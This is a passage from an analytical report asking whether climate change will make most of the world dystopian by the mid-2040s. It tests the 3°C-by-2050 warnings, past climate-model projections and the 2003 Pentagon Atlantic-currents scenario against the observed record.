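# Will climate change make most of the world dystopian by the mid-2040s? Nine forecasts tested against the record

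## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Few scientists dispute that greenhouse gases from fossil fuels, farming and cleared forests are warming the planet, or that the warming brings hotter heatwaves, heavier rain, harsher droughts and rising seas. A far stronger claim is that climate change will make life in most of the world dystopian within two decades, which from December 2026 means by 2046. *Deep Adaptation* (2018), a paper by Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria in England, comes close to this claim. Readers downloaded it more than half a million times in its first year. The 2020 edition describes a movement of people who expect climate change to help bring about the "collapse of societies in most parts of the world" within decades, or who think the collapse has already begun.

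Nobody can test the claim until its terms are defined. "Most of the world" could mean most land, most countries or most people, and the choice can change the answer. *Existential climate-related security risk* (Spratt and Dunlop, 2019), a paper for an Australian think tank, describes a 2050 scenario in which 35 percent of the land, home to 55 percent of humanity, has more than 20 days of lethal heat a year. That would be most of the world by population but not by land area. Since the claim is about how people live, it makes sense to count people.

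"Within two decades" is also ambiguous. Many of the most alarming numbers in the literature are for later dates. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) projects that around 2070, if emissions and population growth are fairly high, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. Living through a disaster by 2046 is also different from making one unavoidable by then. Humanity could commit itself in the 2030s to metres of sea-level rise that arrive over centuries, which would be terrible for later generations but would not make the world dystopian by 2046.

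### A strict and a loose reading

"Dystopian" comes from fiction, and climate science has no agreed definition of it. Two readings cover most of what people seem to mean. On the strict reading, more than half of humanity lives for years on end with mass hunger, a large fall in life expectancy, or no working state. On the loose reading, most people face frequent disasters, higher costs, displacement nearby and harsher politics, while states and food supplies still function. A reader could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere, but separating the two readings keeps evidence of higher food prices and more floods from being mistaken for evidence of famine and anarchy.

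Claims about societal collapse are easy to confuse because the term has more than one meaning. It usually means a rapid, lasting loss of a society's population, institutions and economic complexity over a large area. Bendell defines it more broadly, as an "uneven ending" of people's normal ways of getting food, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning. A family that can no longer insure its house or picture its children's future might meet part of his definition even if it still eats every day and votes in regular elections.

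The strict reading can be tested by measuring hunger, premature death and state breakdown. Hunger is the best documented. UN agencies estimate the number of undernourished people each year, and an international scale classifies famines by food shortage, acute malnutrition and deaths. Life expectancy is the natural measure of premature death because it reflects all deaths, including those where doctors fail to record heat or hunger as the cause. State breakdown is the hardest to measure. Kemp and colleagues use the Fragile States Index, a yearly ranking of countries by instability, but concede that it is a rough and contested proxy. A simpler test is whether a government still controls most of its territory, pays its staff and keeps its courts open.

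Some people already live in such conditions, so the claim has to be about a change. In *Three tough truths about climate*, the businessman and philanthropist Bill Gates (2025) notes that about one person in eight lives in the 30 countries at the bottom of the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Even if everyone in those countries already met the strict reading, an assumption very generous to the claim, the share would still have to rise from an eighth to more than half in 20 years. With world population heading past nine billion, that means more than four and a half billion people. Climate change would also have to be the cause. War, epidemics and debt can starve people on their own, so the fair comparison is with the same world without the warming.

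### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and severity categories

Warnings about the climate come in several logical forms, and each needs a different test.

A forecast is a statement that something will happen by a date, with or without a probability. For example, the *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) from the UN's World Meteorological Organization gives a near-100 percent chance that the present El Niño, a warm phase of the Pacific, will last through January to March 2027, and an 80 percent chance that it will last through March to May. Anyone will be able to check both forecasts by June. A miss on the second would not refute it, because a forecaster who gives 80 percent should be wrong one time in five. Only a series of such forecasts can show whether the probabilities were accurate.

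A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated conditions hold. Kemp and colleagues cite a 2022 projection that the world will warm by 2.4°C by 2100, with a range of 1.9 to 3.0°C, if every country fully carries out its pledges for 2030. If governments break their pledges and the world warms by more, the calculation could still have been right. The World Bank's climate glossary likewise describes projections as resting on assumptions that may or may not come true. The IPCC Data Distribution Centre's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* says a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely".

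Even careful writers blur the line between predictions and projections. Gates writes that the International Energy Agency "predicted" ten years ago that the world would emit 50 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2040, that its "forecast" has since dropped to 30 billion, and that it is "projecting" even less for 2050. He credits the fall to cheaper solar and wind power, batteries and electric cars. If he is right, the conditions changed, so the old figure is weak evidence that the agency's modellers were bad at their job.

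A scenario describes what could happen, to explore the consequences rather than to say how likely they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, says in *Annex I*, the glossary to its latest synthesis report, that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Spratt and Dunlop's account of 2050 is a scenario. They take 2.4°C of warming by mid-century from a published high path, add 0.6°C for feedbacks that they think current models understate, and then describe the results, including more than a billion people displaced from the tropics and the abandonment of large parts of Mumbai, Lagos and Shanghai. But in the discussion that follows, they ask how to avoid "such a probable but catastrophic future". The word "probable" turns the scenario into a forecast, though they have not estimated its probability.

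A severity category describes how bad an outcome would be without indicating how likely it is. Kemp and colleagues propose two: "global decimation" for the loss of a tenth of the world's population and "global catastrophic" for the loss of a quarter, each with severe disruption of systems such as food. At today's population, those losses would be roughly 800 million and two billion people. Kemp and colleagues call the cut-offs partly arbitrary and give no probability for either outcome. Readers who see "global catastrophic" next to a temperature and a year can easily think that scientists expect two billion deaths.

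### Warming, tipping points and who gets hurt

Long-term warming means global surface temperature above the 1850–1900 average, taken over 20 years so that single hot years do not decide it. January to September 2026 was about 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 level, according to Newsweek's *El Niño to push 2026 among hottest years on record* (Trapnell, 2026). November then became the first month on record at 2°C above pre-industrial levels, according to BusinessGreen's *'A planetary pressure cooker'* (2026). Neither figure measures long-term warming, and the November record came as the strongest El Niño since modern records began in 1950 was nearing its peak.

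El Niño is the warm phase of a recurring Pacific cycle, and it raises global temperature for a year or so. Xinhua's *Record-breaking El Nino set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) attributes this to heat released from the tropical Pacific into the air and a shift in atmospheric circulation. El Niño adds no heat to the planet, as the WMO's head, Celeste Saulo, told reporters, though a warmer ocean has more to release. When El Niño ends, temperatures usually fall for a while. Averaging has a drawback too, because in a steadily warming world the mean of the past 20 years describes the climate of about a decade ago.

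A tipping point is a threshold past which a part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, quickly or over centuries. For a claim with a 2046 deadline, the speed of that change matters as much as the threshold. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which about 2°C of warming triggers irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The world could plausibly reach that temperature around mid-century, but the ice would take far longer to disappear.

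Exposure is how many people a hazard reaches, and vulnerability is how badly it harms them. The same heatwave kills far fewer people in a city with air conditioning, clinics and a warning system than in a city without them. Large numbers in climate warnings are very often counts of exposure. For example, the IPCC found, and Kemp and colleagues repeat, that 50 to 75 percent of humanity could face life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century. That is an estimate of how many people would be exposed, not how many would die. Gates describes how researchers at the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab recalculated projected climate deaths to allow for the economic growth they expected in poor countries, which would make people there less vulnerable, and the total fell by more than half. If that growth does not happen, those countries will not have the protection it was expected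 to bring.

### Four positions

Bendell thinks collapse is near or has begun. In his view, the evidence since about 2014 suggests that warming now feeds on itself and that emissions cuts come too late to prevent disruption, so he urges people to prepare practically and emotionally. He grants that his paper does not prove collapse is inevitable. *Finding Freedom amidst Climate Collapse*, a World Literature Today review of his later book *Breaking Together*, reports that he thinks collapse is already under way and will seriously disrupt most people's lives by the end of this decade. Spratt and Dunlop also call climate change a "near- to mid-term existential threat to human civilisation" and accuse the IPCC of reticence, but they think a mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War could still avert the worst.

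The IPCC and most climate scientists expect grave but uneven damage. The panel groups the dangers into five "reasons for concern", ranging from threatened ecosystems and extreme weather to abrupt, irreversible change. Its latest assessment rates all five as high or very high risks between 2°C and 3°C of warming. One of the five is the distribution of harm, since the places with the least money to adapt tend to suffer most. The panel has not forecast worldwide collapse by the 2040s, but many of the IPCC authors who answered a Guardian survey in 2024 were gloomier than its reports and foresaw a "semi-dystopian" future.

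Kemp and colleagues occupy different ground: researchers have studied the worst cases too little for anyone to dismiss them.

The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg has argued for years that warming will slow the improvement in human welfare without reversing it. Gates reached a similar conclusion in an October 2025 memo addressed to that year's UN climate summit. He expects 2°C to 3°C of warming by 2100, rejects the idea that it will "decimate civilization" within a few decades, and expects people to go on living well "in most places on Earth for the foreseeable future". He thinks poverty and disease remain the larger threats to the poor. Deccan Herald (2025) pointed out the same day that the memo left out tipping points such as changes in ocean currents and the loss of ice sheets. Gates accepts that the climate may prove worse than current models project, and treats this as a reason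 to make clean technology cheap sooner.

Much of this disagreement is about vulnerability and how to treat outcomes of unknown probability. Gates's temperature range is in line with IPCC projections. The positions also differ in how testable they are. Observers can check, at least roughly, Bendell's prediction of disruption by the end of the decade and Gates's prediction that people will thrive in most places. The position that some outcomes are "too little studied to dismiss" is advice about research, so no harvest or death rate in 2046 could refute it.

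### The choice of cases

The claim can't be settled for two decades, but people have been making similar predictions for much longer. This report examines nine of them, each tied to a mechanism such as heat, failed harvests or rising seas. Several have passed their deadlines, including the forecast of fifty million climate refugees by 2010, and can be compared with what happened. Others, such as 3°C of warming by 2050 and an actuaries' report on billions of deaths, can be checked only for their reasoning and against events so far. The selection includes a success as well as failures, because a list of failures alone would make any warning look foolish. It also covers the Arctic, South Asia, the Gulf, Syria and Atlantic Europe, since a forecast that fails globally can still come true in one region.

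Well-known predictions are not a random sample, because newspapers repeat dramatic predictions more than cautious ones. The share of these nine that failed therefore does not show how often such forecasts fail in general. The cases are more useful for showing whether a forecast went wrong in the physics, in the number of people exposed, or in its assumptions about how those people and their governments would act.

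## Three degrees by 2050: how warm the world is likely to be

Spratt and Dunlop's 2019 scenario puts warming at 3°C by 2050, and most of the harms they describe depend on that figure. In the scenario, governments do little before 2030, by which time the world has warmed by 1.6°C, and emissions then fall too slowly. By 2050 the sea has risen by half a metre, crop yields have fallen by a fifth and about two billion people are short of water. The political part draws on a scenario that American security experts wrote in 2007, in which floods and migration strain even rich nations and nuclear war is possible.

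They call 3°C "far from an extreme scenario", because the study behind their baseline, by the climate scientists Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan, gave a 5 percent chance of 3.5 to 4°C or more by 2050. But they show no calculation for the 0.6°C of warming from feedbacks they added to that study's 2.4°C.

### How a scenario became a headline

In June 2019 the science-news site IFLScience covered the paper under a headline about a "High Likelihood Of Human Civilization Coming To An End" within 30 years. Spratt and Dunlop had taken the phrase from a 2018 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies catastrophic risks. They applied it to unspecified "high-end scenarios", in which they thought the destruction would be too great to model, but they gave no date, and IFLScience added the 30-year deadline.

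Six scientists reviewed the article for Science Feedback's *Claim that human civilization could end in 30 years is speculative* (2019), and the article scored −1.4 on a credibility scale from −2 to +2. Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office pointed out that even in the scenario, collapse only begins around 2050 and takes a long time. Willem Huiskamp of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research asked how anyone could call an outcome highly likely while admitting they could not model it. Global News covered the scenario more carefully, telling its readers that it was a potential outcome for policymakers to consider and not a prediction.

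The reviewers criticised the paper as well as the press. Betts thought it had overstated peer-reviewed science, some of which was already controversial. Peter Kalmus, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was more sympathetic to the warning but wished that Spratt and Dunlop had left out human extinction, for which he saw no scientific basis. Their think tank, Breakthrough, later published *The Third Degree*, a discussion paper with supporting evidence for a 3°C scenario that it conceded was "contentious".

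### The German societies' warning

Six years later, in June 2025, the more authoritative German Physical Society (DPG) and German Meteorological Society (DMG) adopted an appeal to politicians with the same number. The *Joint Call of the Deutsche Meteorologische Gesellschaft and the Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft* warns of a "danger" of 3°C by 2050 but gives no probability. About 15 scientists spent 18 months on it. They cite evidence that the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than most researchers assumed, that cleaner air lets in more sunlight, and that warming may be thinning the cloud cover.

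The societies' representatives qualified the warning when journalists and politicians pressed them. Klaus Richter, the DPG's president, told *Die Zeit*, in an interview translated by Worldcrunch, that this was "not a forecast in the strict sense" and that 3°C by 2050 was among the IPCC's worst cases. Dynes's *A Mid-Century World Few Are Prepared For* quotes him as saying that it is "not the most probable outcome". Gunther Seckmeyer, a meteorologist who helped draft the appeal, told a German parliamentary committee that the world might pass 2°C as early as 2032 and that he could no longer rule out 3°C by 2050. He asked the members not to mistake this for a prediction, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 5. Sitzung* (2025).

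The press release for the appeal, DPG and ExtremWetterKongress' *Klimaforschende wenden sich an die deutsche Politik* (2025), stated more bluntly in its headline that the world could reach three degrees as soon as about 2050. In the text, too, the societies write only that they cannot rule it out. That is hard to prove wrong, because even if long-term warming stands at 2.2°C in 2050, the societies will still have been right that in 2025 nobody could rule out 3°C. The DMG's chairman, Frank Böttcher, compared the advice to keeping a fire brigade ready without knowing where a fire will start. The comparison is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't indicate how likely 3°C by 2050 is.

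### November 2026 and the long-term average

Since then the world has had its warmest month on record relative to the 1850–1900 level. *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) puts November 2026 at 2.05°C above that level, up from the previous record of 1.77°C in December 2023. The figure comes from ERA5, a European dataset that combines weather observations with a computer model and goes back to 1940. *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week* (Baddour, 2026) reports that November had 15 days above 2°C, including the first full week, compared with only five such days in all the time before. Datasets have lately differed by as much as 0.1°C, so other groups may put the month slightly below 2°C.

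Most of the jump above earlier records came from El Niño. In the part of the central Pacific that scientists use to measure it, the sea surface was about half a degree warmer than in November 2015, the previous record. Past big El Niños lifted their hottest month 0.35°C to 0.45°C above the long-term trend, and this one has reached 0.59°C so far. The rest of November's 2.05°C, nearly 1.5°C, is the long-term trend and will remain when the Pacific cools.

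The air usually responds to Pacific warming about three months later, so the highest temperatures may still be ahead. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, expects 2026 to average about 1.52°C across six datasets and 2027 about 1.7°C, with a 96 percent chance that 2027 will be the hottest year on record. Neither year would be much evidence about 2046, because a steadily warming world should produce a record year during a record El Niño.

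The 20-year average, which smooths out such spikes, is about 1.4°C to 1.5°C. It can pass a threshold many years after the first month does. The first month above 1°C came in March 1990, but the 20-year average didn't reach that level until 2011. The first month above 1.5°C came in January 2016, and Hausfather expects the average to follow between 2026 and 2029. AWI, Germany's polar research institute, estimates 2028 or 2029. The gap has shrunk because the world is warming faster.

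The Earth's energy imbalance also helps to separate lasting warming from the swings of the Pacific. It is the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it sends back to space, so it measures how fast the whole planet is gaining heat. According to Hausfather, satellite measurements show that it more than doubled, from around 0.5 watts per square metre in the 2000s to around 1.25 over the past decade. Over the whole surface of the planet, the later figure comes to about 640 trillion watts, roughly thirty times the rate at which humanity uses energy. Most of the heat goes into the ocean.

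### The arithmetic of three degrees

Warming over the past 30 years has averaged 0.28°C a decade. It has sped up, and Hausfather puts the current rate at 0.34°C a decade. If warming continues at either rate, the 20-year average will reach 2°C between about 2043 and 2047. He calls this a simple extrapolation, and it doesn't account for what governments will do.

The warming trend now stands at about 1.48°C. To reach 3°C by mid-2050, about 23 and a half years away, the world would have to warm by another 1.52°C, or about 0.65°C a decade, starting now. That is nearly twice the faster of the two recent rates. If warming took time to speed up, the later rate would have to be even higher.

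| Assumption | Long-term warming at the end of 2046 | In mid-2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 0.28°C a decade | 2.0°C | 2.1°C |
| Steady 0.34°C a decade | 2.2°C | 2.3°C |
| 0.34°C a decade, still accelerating as it has since the 1970s | 2.2°C | 2.4°C |
| 0.65°C a decade from now on | 2.8°C | 3.0°C |

The rate of warming has roughly doubled since the late twentieth century, increasing by about 0.04°C per decade each decade. If that increase continues, as the third row assumes, the trend reaches only about 2.4°C in 2050. This is also the baseline that Spratt and Dunlop took from Xu and Ramanathan. That baseline therefore still looks possible, if rather high, but the extra 0.6°C needed to reach 3°C has little support. If Seckmeyer meant the long-term average, his 2°C by 2032 would require warming of nearly 0.9°C a decade, even faster than 3°C by 2050 would. A single year at 2°C by then would be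 much less surprising.

Individual months will exceed all these figures. On current trends, a month like November 2026 will be ordinary by the late 2040s, and the hottest months of a big El Niño will reach 2.5°C. With continued acceleration and an El Niño as strong as this one, a single month in 2050 could come close to 3°C. Headlines would then seem to confirm the 2019 scenario, although long-term warming would be more than half a degree lower.

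### Is warming accelerating?

Researchers have argued for years about whether warming has sped up, partly because strong El Niños near the end of a record can make the trend steeper. Grant Foster, a statistician, and Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist at the Potsdam Institute, estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, and subtracted them from the temperature record. In the adjusted record, the world warmed faster in the decade after 2015 than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945. The energy imbalance is also rising, so it has become hard to argue that the rate of warming hasn't changed.

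Scientists agree less about the cause. Burning coal and heavy ship fuel releases sulphur, which forms tiny particles called aerosols. These cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter. China's clean-air policies and new rules for ship fuel have cut this pollution sharply. Aerosols wash out of the air within days or weeks, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so cutting the pollution quickly exposes warming that the aerosols had offset.

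James Hansen, who ran NASA's climate institute for three decades, draws a more worrying conclusion from this. If aerosols offset more warming than most scientists thought, greenhouse gases must have caused more warming than thermometers recorded. The climate would then be more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and future emissions would do more damage. Hansen puts the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 4.5°C, while the IPCC's best estimate is 3°C. DPG and DMG lean towards Hansen's view, treating the upper end of a 2°C to 5°C range as more likely. Yet Hansen and his colleagues expected in 2025 that the world would reach 2°C by about 2045, well within the range Hausfather gets by extending the recent trend. A higher sensitivity matters more for the end of the century, because the ocean takes decades to warm.

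Cleaning up aerosols can also speed up warming only temporarily, because the effect ends once the air is clean. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that human influences other than greenhouse gases, mainly aerosols, were offsetting between 0 and 0.8°C of warming. If the true figure is near the top of that range, cleaner air could still add a lot of warming.

Feedbacks are harder to bound. DPG and DMG point out that carbon dioxide rose by more than 3.5 parts per million in 2024, the largest increase since direct measurements began, and take this as a sign that land ecosystems are absorbing less of it. They may be right, but carbon dioxide usually rises faster around an El Niño, when drought and fire weaken tropical forests, and one year is not enough to confirm this.

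Much of the acceleration was also expected. Spratt (2024), in *Collision Course*, reports that the latest climate models project warming of about 0.3°C a decade from 2015 to 2050 on a middling emissions path, close to the rate observed since 2010. AWI also finds that observations now fit models that project moderate to stronger warming better than those that project mild warming. The faster warming mostly rules out the optimistic projections, but the rate is still not close to 0.65°C a decade.

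In 2019 Spratt and Dunlop expected the world to pass 1.5°C around 2030 and 2°C around 2045, when by their account the IPCC was projecting 1.5°C around 2040. Kalmus objected that rising emissions would not make warming accelerate, because temperature depends on the percentage increase in carbon dioxide, so even exponential growth in carbon dioxide would produce steady warming. But Spratt and Dunlop had also named falling aerosol pollution as a reason for faster warming, and their dates now look good. In *Collision Course*, Spratt still expects 3°C or more unless emissions fall quickly, and he complains about "poorly-informed doomerism" that goes beyond the credible literature.

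### How much emissions can change by 2046

Cutting emissions has a large effect on the climate of 2100 but a small one on that of the early 2040s. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air over many decades, so a few years of lower emissions barely change the total. Closing coal plants also removes aerosols that cool the planet, which cancels some of the early benefit.

The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated warming under five emissions paths, from very rapid cuts to very high growth. Its best estimates range from 1.5°C to 1.6°C for 2021–2040, from 1.6°C to 2.4°C for 2041–2060, and from 1.4°C to 4.4°C for 2081–2100. The lowest path already looks out of reach because it assumed steep cuts from 2020. The remaining uncertainty about 2046 is therefore mostly about how the climate responds, and much less about what governments decide next.

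If the models are roughly right, the chance of 3°C by 2050 is well below one in twenty. On the highest path, the IPCC's range for 2041–2060 is 1.9°C to 3.0°C, with about a 5 percent chance of anything hotter. On the middle path, the top of the range is 2.5°C. Researchers now consider the highest path unlikely, according to the German newspaper junge Welt, and its replacement leads to about 3.3°C by 2100. The UN expects current policies to lead to about 2.8°C by 2100, Spektrum's *Klimawandel* reports, and Rahmstorf (2025) notes that the range around that estimate extends to 3.9°C.

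### How well past projections did

Spratt and Dunlop think the models are wrong because they leave out important feedbacks. One way to check is to compare earlier models' projections with what happened afterwards. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, did this for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each with five temperature records, from the year of publication to 2017 or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. This is a much harder test than reproducing the past, since modellers can adjust a model until it matches temperatures they already know.

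The first test compared the projected and observed rates of warming. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95 percent margin of error around the difference between the two rates included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four showed too much warming, and three showed too little.

But a model can have the physics right and still miss because its makers guessed wrong about future pollution. So Hausfather and colleagues also compared how much warming each model produced for a given push on the climate. Scientists call this push radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, which gives a simple formula:

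implied warming at doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

For example, a model that warms by 0.5°C while the forcing grows by 1 watt has an implied warming of 1.85°C. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, two were too high and one was too low.

The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no warming. The average was 0.69 on both tests. That is impressive for the oldest models, which were built when many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

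Hansen's 1988 projections, which he presented to the US Congress, show why the second test matters. His middle scenario, which he considered the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54 percent, and critics of climate science have often used it against him. Most of the error arose because methane and halocarbons, industrial gases that include some that damage the ozone layer, increased more slowly than he had assumed. The amount of warming his model produced for a given forcing was consistent with observations.

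Some of the good scores are partly due to luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the time the ocean takes to warm up, which made their temperatures respond too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the total warming effect of the gases too weak. The two errors roughly cancelled out.

If the models had been missing large feedbacks, most of their projections should have been too cool, but Hausfather and colleagues found no such pattern. They tested only the global average temperature, so their result is little evidence that models get rainfall or extreme heat right in a particular place. Their comparison also stops in 2017, before the hottest years on record, and it cannot rule out a feedback that begins only at temperatures the world had not reached by then.

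## The Pentagon's 2003 scenario and the Atlantic currents that warm Europe

The ocean currents that warm northern Europe may fail beyond a threshold that the world has not yet reached. If they failed, the region could cool sharply while most of the planet kept warming. In October 2003 two consultants, Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall, wrote a scenario for the US Defense Department in which such a failure leads to a twenty-year catastrophe. *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* (Schwartz and Randall, 2003) gives years for its main events, and nearly all of those years have passed.

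### Twenty years of disaster, with dates

Schwartz and Randall modelled the scenario on a cold spell 8,200 years ago that is recorded in Greenland's ice. After a long period of warming, Greenland's average temperature dropped by about 5°F (roughly 3°C), and the cold lasted about a century. They thought a collapse of the Atlantic currents might have caused it. They chose it as a middle case. It was much shorter and milder than the Younger Dryas, a 1,300-year cold period that began about 12,700 years ago, but harsher than the Little Ice Age of 1300 to 1850.

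The scenario opens with warming of 0.5°F (0.28°C) a decade, which matches the average of the past 30 years. In 2007 a storm breaks through the Dutch sea defences and makes The Hague unlivable. Levees fail in California's Sacramento delta, and by 2010 most of the Arctic's floating ice disappears in summer. That year, after rain and meltwater have freshened the North Atlantic for about six decades, the currents that warm Europe begin to collapse. By 2020 northern Europe has cooled by up to 6°F (3.3°C), lost nearly 30 percent of its rain and acquired a climate "more like Siberia's".

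In the scenario, shortages of food, water and energy lead to wars. Schwartz and Randall took this idea from the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc, who argues that people forced to choose between starving and raiding have always raided. The United States and Australia, which can feed themselves, close their borders. Elsewhere, countries fight over rivers and farmland, and countries including Japan, Germany and Egypt acquire nuclear weapons.

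Schwartz and Randall hedged their scenario heavily. The climate scientists they interviewed had warned them that the changes would probably be limited to a few regions and might be considerably smaller. Schwartz and Randall called the risk "uncertain and quite possibly small", and wrote that the event could begin that year or many years later. They explained that they wanted to "dramatize the impact climate change could have on society", not to make a prediction.

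They did not always keep to this. In their recommendations they urged the United States to prepare for the "inevitable effects" of abrupt climate change, which they thought would probably come whatever people did. A caption under a graph of falling salinity describes early evidence that a collapse "may be imminent". These phrases present the scenario as a forecast, as Spratt and Dunlop's word "probable" did sixteen years later.

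### "Now the Pentagon tells Bush"

The British newspaper The Observer obtained the document in February 2004. In *Now the Pentagon tells Bush*, Townsend and Harris (2004) wrote that the document "predicts" that a sudden shift in the climate could push the world to "the edge of anarchy", a phrase that does not appear in Schwartz and Randall's text. A line under the headline said Britain "will be 'Siberian' in less than 20 years". The article also said major European cities would sink beneath rising seas, but in the scenario a storm floods a few Dutch cities.

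Townsend and Harris quoted the word "plausible" but left out the scientists' warning, the statement that the risk might be small, and the explanation that the aim was to dramatize. They also described the report as secret and suppressed. The archived copy is labeled "unclassified" and "approved for public release", but officials could still have tried to keep it quiet for four months, as a former government employee alleged.

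Calling the scenario the Pentagon's view gave it extra authority. Sir John Houghton, a former head of Britain's Met Office, told The Observer that if the Pentagon was sending out "that sort of message", the document was important. AFP's *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned* (2004) quotes Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon adviser who had ordered the study, as saying that "much of what this study predicts is still speculation". Even Marshall, who was playing the study down, described it as making predictions. Journalists have since read other scenarios as predictions, including one about billions of deaths in an actuaries' report.

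### What happened on those dates

| Year | In the scenario | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A storm makes The Hague unlivable | A large storm surge came in November, and the Dutch defences held |
| 2010 | The Atlantic currents begin to collapse | They weakened by about 30 percent in 2009–10, then largely recovered |
| 2010–2020 | Northern Europe cools by up to 3.3°C | Europe warmed, and 2020 was its hottest year on record up to then |
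| 2012 | Cold and drought push Scandinavians south | No such exodus; in 2015 refugees headed north to Germany and Sweden |
| 2015 | EU members skirmish over food and water | No such fighting |
| 2018 | Russia joins the EU | Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022 |
| 2025 | The EU nears collapse and China falls into civil war | Neither happened |

The scenario failed badly as a forecast. Its wars depended on a collapse of the currents that never came, so their absence is little evidence of how people would behave if the currents did collapse. The missing collapse doesn't explain why The Hague never flooded, because that prediction depended only on the warming that did happen. The physical hazard was plausible. In November 2007 the North Sea rose high enough for the Dutch to shut the storm barrier near Rotterdam, the first time they had needed it in a storm.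 Schwartz and Randall had underestimated the defences of a rich country that has lived with floods for centuries.

The world came closest to the scenario during the dip of 2009–10. The dip contributed to a 128-millimetre jump in sea level north of New York City over two years, according to Keating's Carbon Brief explainer, *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?* But researchers attribute much of the dip to unusual winds.

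### How the Atlantic carries heat

Oceanographers call these currents the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface. It loses heat to the air in the seas around Greenland and Norway, becomes denser and sinks. It then flows south at depth, and much of it eventually rises around Antarctica, where strong winds draw it up. The Gulf Stream is part of the northward flow, but winds drive most of it, so it would not stop if the overturning did.

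The flow averages about 17 sverdrups, a unit equal to a million cubic metres of water a second. At the latitude of the Bahamas the Atlantic carries about 1.2 petawatts of heat north, nearly sixty times the rate at which humanity uses energy. A rough calculation explains how:

heat carried = flow × heat capacity of seawater × temperature difference

1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts ≈ (17 × 10⁶ m³ per second) × (4.1 × 10⁶ joules per m³ per °C) × 17°C

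In other words, the water going north is about 17°C warmer than the water coming back.

Fresh water can weaken the flow because it is lighter than salt water. Melting ice, rain and rivers dilute the surface of the North Atlantic, so less of it sinks. The weaker flow then brings less salt from the tropics, which leaves the north fresher still. In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel found that this feedback could produce two stable states, one strong and one weak. In the textbook version of his model:

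flow = k × (αΔT − βΔS)

Here ΔT is how much colder the northern water is than the southern, and ΔS is how much fresher. The constants α and β turn these into differences in density, and k converts density into flow. The flow also has to carry in enough salt to offset the fresh water arriving in the north, and the amount it can offset is proportional to:

(αΔT − βΔS) × ΔS

This quantity is largest when βΔS is half of αΔT, where the flow is half what temperature alone would drive. With any more fresh water, the strong state no longer exists and the circulation weakens on its own. Removing a little of the fresh water afterwards does not restore it.

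The model has no winds, eddies or Southern Ocean. Scientists have also become less sure that fresh water would be the trigger. According to *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026), warming changes the heat balance of the sinking regions at least ten times as much as it changes their supply of fresh water, even counting melt from Greenland. Warmer air takes less heat out of the sea, so the surface water stays too light to sink. The event 8,200 years ago is therefore an imperfect guide, because most researchers think fresh water set it off when a huge glacial lake in North America burst into the ocean, and no such lake exists today.

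Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks also explain why a collapse would take so long. In climate models, the deep winter mixing that feeds the sinking fails first, over 20 to 30 years. But a large store of dense water remains one to two kilometres down on the western side of the Atlantic and keeps driving the southward flow until mixing and currents deplete it. The full shutdown therefore takes 50 to 100 years.

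### Can anyone put a date on it?

In the 2023 paper *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Danish researchers Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen tried to estimate when this system of currents would collapse. Keating reports that they expected a collapse between 2037 and 2109, most likely around the middle of the century. The early part of that range falls before 2046.

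Their method relies on critical slowing down. A system close to a threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its swings get larger and each year looks more like the one before. The Ditlevsens looked for these signs in the surface temperature of the North Atlantic south of Greenland, which they used as a stand-in for the currents. They assumed that the system followed a simple equation with added random noise:

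dx/dt = −b(x² − α)

The stable state is at x = √α, and the system returns to it at a rate of 2b√α. As α falls towards zero, recovery slows, and at zero the stable state disappears. The Ditlevsens estimated how fast α had been falling and got their date by extending that trend to zero.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, ran the method on 10,000 artificial data series from a system that cannot tip, and it produced a collapse date every time. Because the method assumes that a threshold exists, it can't show that there is none. It also assumes that the system is approaching the threshold at a steady pace, which for the Atlantic would fit only an extreme path of rising emissions. The records are also a problem because sea temperature is an imperfect measure of the currents and ships took far fewer readings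 in the nineteenth century.

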